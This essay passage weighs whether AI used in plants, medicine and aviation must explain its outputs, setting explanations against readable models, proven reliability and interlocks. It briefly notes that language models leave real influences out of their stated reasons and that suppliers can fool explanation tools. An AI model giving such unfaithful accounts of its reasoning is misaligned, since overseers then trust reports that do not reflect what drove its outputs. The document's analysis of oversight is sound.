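The strongest example in favour of requiring an explanation comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models trained on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A model made of readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, because the hospital sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where they did well. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. Testing on more records from the same hospital would only have confirmed the rule. The researchers found the problem by reading it. They decided against a more accurate neural network because it could have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

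However, engineers can often judge an output without an explanation. On pump 417, the hand reading would have shown that the alarm was false, regardless of the explanation.

Correct reasons can also fail to expose an error. The Pharmaceutical Online column describes a European drug company that its author advised. The company used AI to rate the risk of production problems. Each rating looked reasonable, and quality staff approved it. When reviewers compared several months of ratings, they found that one site had never received a rating above medium. The model had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The model gave low ratings when words such as "sterile" were missing.

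The tool might have explained one of those ratings as "no high-risk terms found". That would have been faithful to the model and would have reassured most reviewers. A check for unfamiliar inputs or a monthly count by site would have revealed the fault sooner. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on.

So the premise is too strong. Reasons are one way to judge an output, and they matter most when the engineer has no independent measurement and when using the model will change the circumstances behind its good record.

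### Whether current methods supply the reasons

For a model with a few inputs, an analyst can calculate exact Shapley values, and a technician can check the reading behind the largest one. The heat maps at the Siemens factory helped workers follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones, so explanations do not have to be perfect to be useful. A legal duty to provide explanations would also give suppliers a reason to improve them.

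This is nonetheless the weakest of the four premises. Explanation methods give conflicting results, suppliers can fool them, and language models leave influences out of their stated reasons. If a regulator requires an explanation but no test of its faithfulness, a supplier can comply with fluent text. Drapeau thinks that a plausible story can be worse than no explanation, because it creates confidence that the evidence does not support. The US radiologists accepted more of the AI's errors when they had a heat map, which is some evidence for this view.

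The argument therefore supports a narrower rule than the one originally proposed. A regulator can reasonably require explanations from a supplier whose explanation method has passed tests on the model in question. The rule also has to cover systems for which no method passes, and experts disagree mainly about what to do with those.

### Readable models

European pilots' unions object to "black boxes" on the flight deck, systems whose workings the crew cannot follow. Pilots are responsible for the aircraft and are on board if the system is wrong. A ban on anything opaque would be hard to apply consistently, since few pilots could follow the code in today's flight computers either. The difference is that conventional software has written requirements, so the crew can learn from a manual what it will do.

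In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong some of the time, because an explanation that matched the model in every case could replace the model. An engineer who does not know which explanations are wrong can't fully trust any of them. Rudin recommends using interpretable models instead, since their own rules explain their outputs.

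Rudin argues that, contrary to a common assumption, readable models need not be less accurate when each input already means something, such as a temperature or a person's age. In one of Rudin's examples, a short list of rules using only age, sex and number of past offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, software used in US courts. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would bar an opaque model wherever a readable one performs as well. A milder rule would require suppliers to report how well the best readable model performed.

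A plant can use the milder version to estimate the cost of readability. Suppose a readable rule catches 93% of failing bearings and wrongly flags 6% of healthy pumps, while the existing model catches 95% and wrongly flags 5%. In each round, the readable rule would miss an average of 0.2 more failing bearings at €40,000 each and cause about ten more manual checks at €400 each, for a total of roughly €12,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on the likelihood of a hidden fault like the logger rule, which a mechanic reading the model would probably notice within minutes.

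Rudin's case is less convincing for raw vibration signals, photographs and free text, where a single input such as one pixel means nothing to an engineer. Researchers build more readable models for images, but a plant that wants an assistant to search 30 years of work orders cannot buy a readable equivalent.

### Proven reliability

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, would accept some systems that nobody can explain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is yet certain why lithium steadies moods. Trials showed that the drugs helped. Doctors have also relied on well-explained treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful because the theory behind them was wrong. London concludes that regulators should ask for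 evidence that a system is accurate and reliable, and should limit its use to the tasks that evidence covers.

The limit on tasks matters to this view because the same readings that meant an 81% chance of a failing bearing at one plant meant about 30% at another. The model's record at the first plant would therefore not justify using it at the second.

Collecting enough evidence is difficult because failing bearings are rare, whereas medical trials can enrol thousands of patients. To show with 95% confidence that the model catches at least 95% of failing bearings, it would have to catch 59 in a row, which would take about six rounds of the 1,000 pumps. A model that catches exactly 95% would pass that test only about one time in twenty. If the plant could tolerate only one miss in 10,000, the model would have to catch about 30,000 failing bearings in a row, more than any plant will ever have.

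Aspirin also stays the same from year to year, whereas suppliers update their models, and each retraining makes the old record weaker evidence about the model now in service. The asthma case is a problem for London's argument too, because the evidence for the model looked excellent until someone asked what would happen when doctors acted on its predictions. A trial comparing patients treated with and without the model's advice would have revealed the danger, but it would also have exposed some patients to it.

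### Protection outside the model

Adelard, the consultancy that advised the UK nuclear regulator, doubts that current explanations can support a safety case. It has little more confidence in testing, because a learned model has no full specification to test against. Adelard recommends assessing the whole arrangement of people, equipment and software before the AI component. If the rest of the system can tolerate the AI's mistakes, with monitors and interlocks providing much of that protection, engineers may not need to know why the AI makes them.

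However, Adelard also expects operators to act as intelligent supervisors who diagnose the AI's faults as they appear. They need to know at least which readings the system relied on, so explanations still have a smaller role, helping operators diagnose faults rather than giving regulators proof.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) has come to a similar view through RegLab, a project that brings together nuclear regulators, operators and technology companies, including the regulators of the UK, the US, Canada, France, Japan and Spain. Participants considered a hypothetical AI system that monitors live plant data for anomalies. NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* records their conclusion that explainable AI is essential to a safety justification but insufficient when a mistake could have serious consequences. The plant still needs defence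 in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident. Participants gave equal weight to the quality of the data behind the model.

Calling explanations "essential" is a strong claim, because current methods often fail to deliver them. Taken literally, it would rule out any system whose explanations fail the tests, including most language models. Participants also wanted AI systems to "show their working" with evidence that auditors can measure, and a good test record might partly meet that demand. These are the considered opinions of people who license and run reactors, but they are based on discussion of an invented case, not on operating experience.

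CISA and its partner agencies were more cautious in their December 2025 guidance for industrial plants. They treat AI decisions that nobody can explain as a risk, and leave open whether the available explanation tools are good enough to address it. Their position reflects the evidence accurately but is of limited help to a plant manager deciding whether to buy.

### Checking, time and the cost of an error

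Much of the disagreement arises because people have different decisions in mind. London writes about medical diagnosis, Rudin mostly about courts and lending, and the pilots about the cockpit.

| Decision | Can the engineer check the output directly? | Time available | Consequence of a bad error | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a pump bearing | Yes, with a hand reading | Days | A €40,000 failure | One reason that a technician can check |
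| Approve a circuit board | Yes, by looking at it | Seconds | A faulty product | A mark showing where to look |
| Choose a diversion airport | Partly, by radio | Minutes | Many deaths | Reasons, including what the system left out |
| Follow an automatic command just before landing | No | A second or two | Many deaths | Proven reliability, training and an independent safeguard |

When a check costs €400 and the plant has days to make it, the dispute between Rudin and London hardly matters, because the engineer checks the pump and a poor explanation wastes some time at worst. This holds only while engineers keep checking. If an assistant makes more recommendations than they can verify, its outputs need the same evidence as outputs that nobody can check.

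EASA accepts that an explanation is useless if it arrives with a command one second before landing. The pilots' objection to black boxes still applies in that case, but the crew has to gain their understanding in training, long before the flight. This favours readable models over explanations added afterwards, because a crew can learn a short rule in advance and predict what it will do, but can't learn thousands of explanations that each cover a single output. If no readable model can do the job, the system needs a proven record, and the crew needs to know which conditions that record covers.

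The worst errors are usually rare, so London's approach has little evidence about them. An explanation does not solve this, because it can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer. Independent protection helps more, provided that the same fault, such as one in a shared sensor, cannot cause both the model's mistake and the protection's failure.

In June, EMA asked its experts whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would suffice. Stopping a reactor's cooling pump on the advice of a language model is a good candidate. If nobody can measure the bearing in time and there is no standby pump, wrongly stopping the pump and wrongly keeping it running are both dangerous, and no interlock can detect which choice is wrong.
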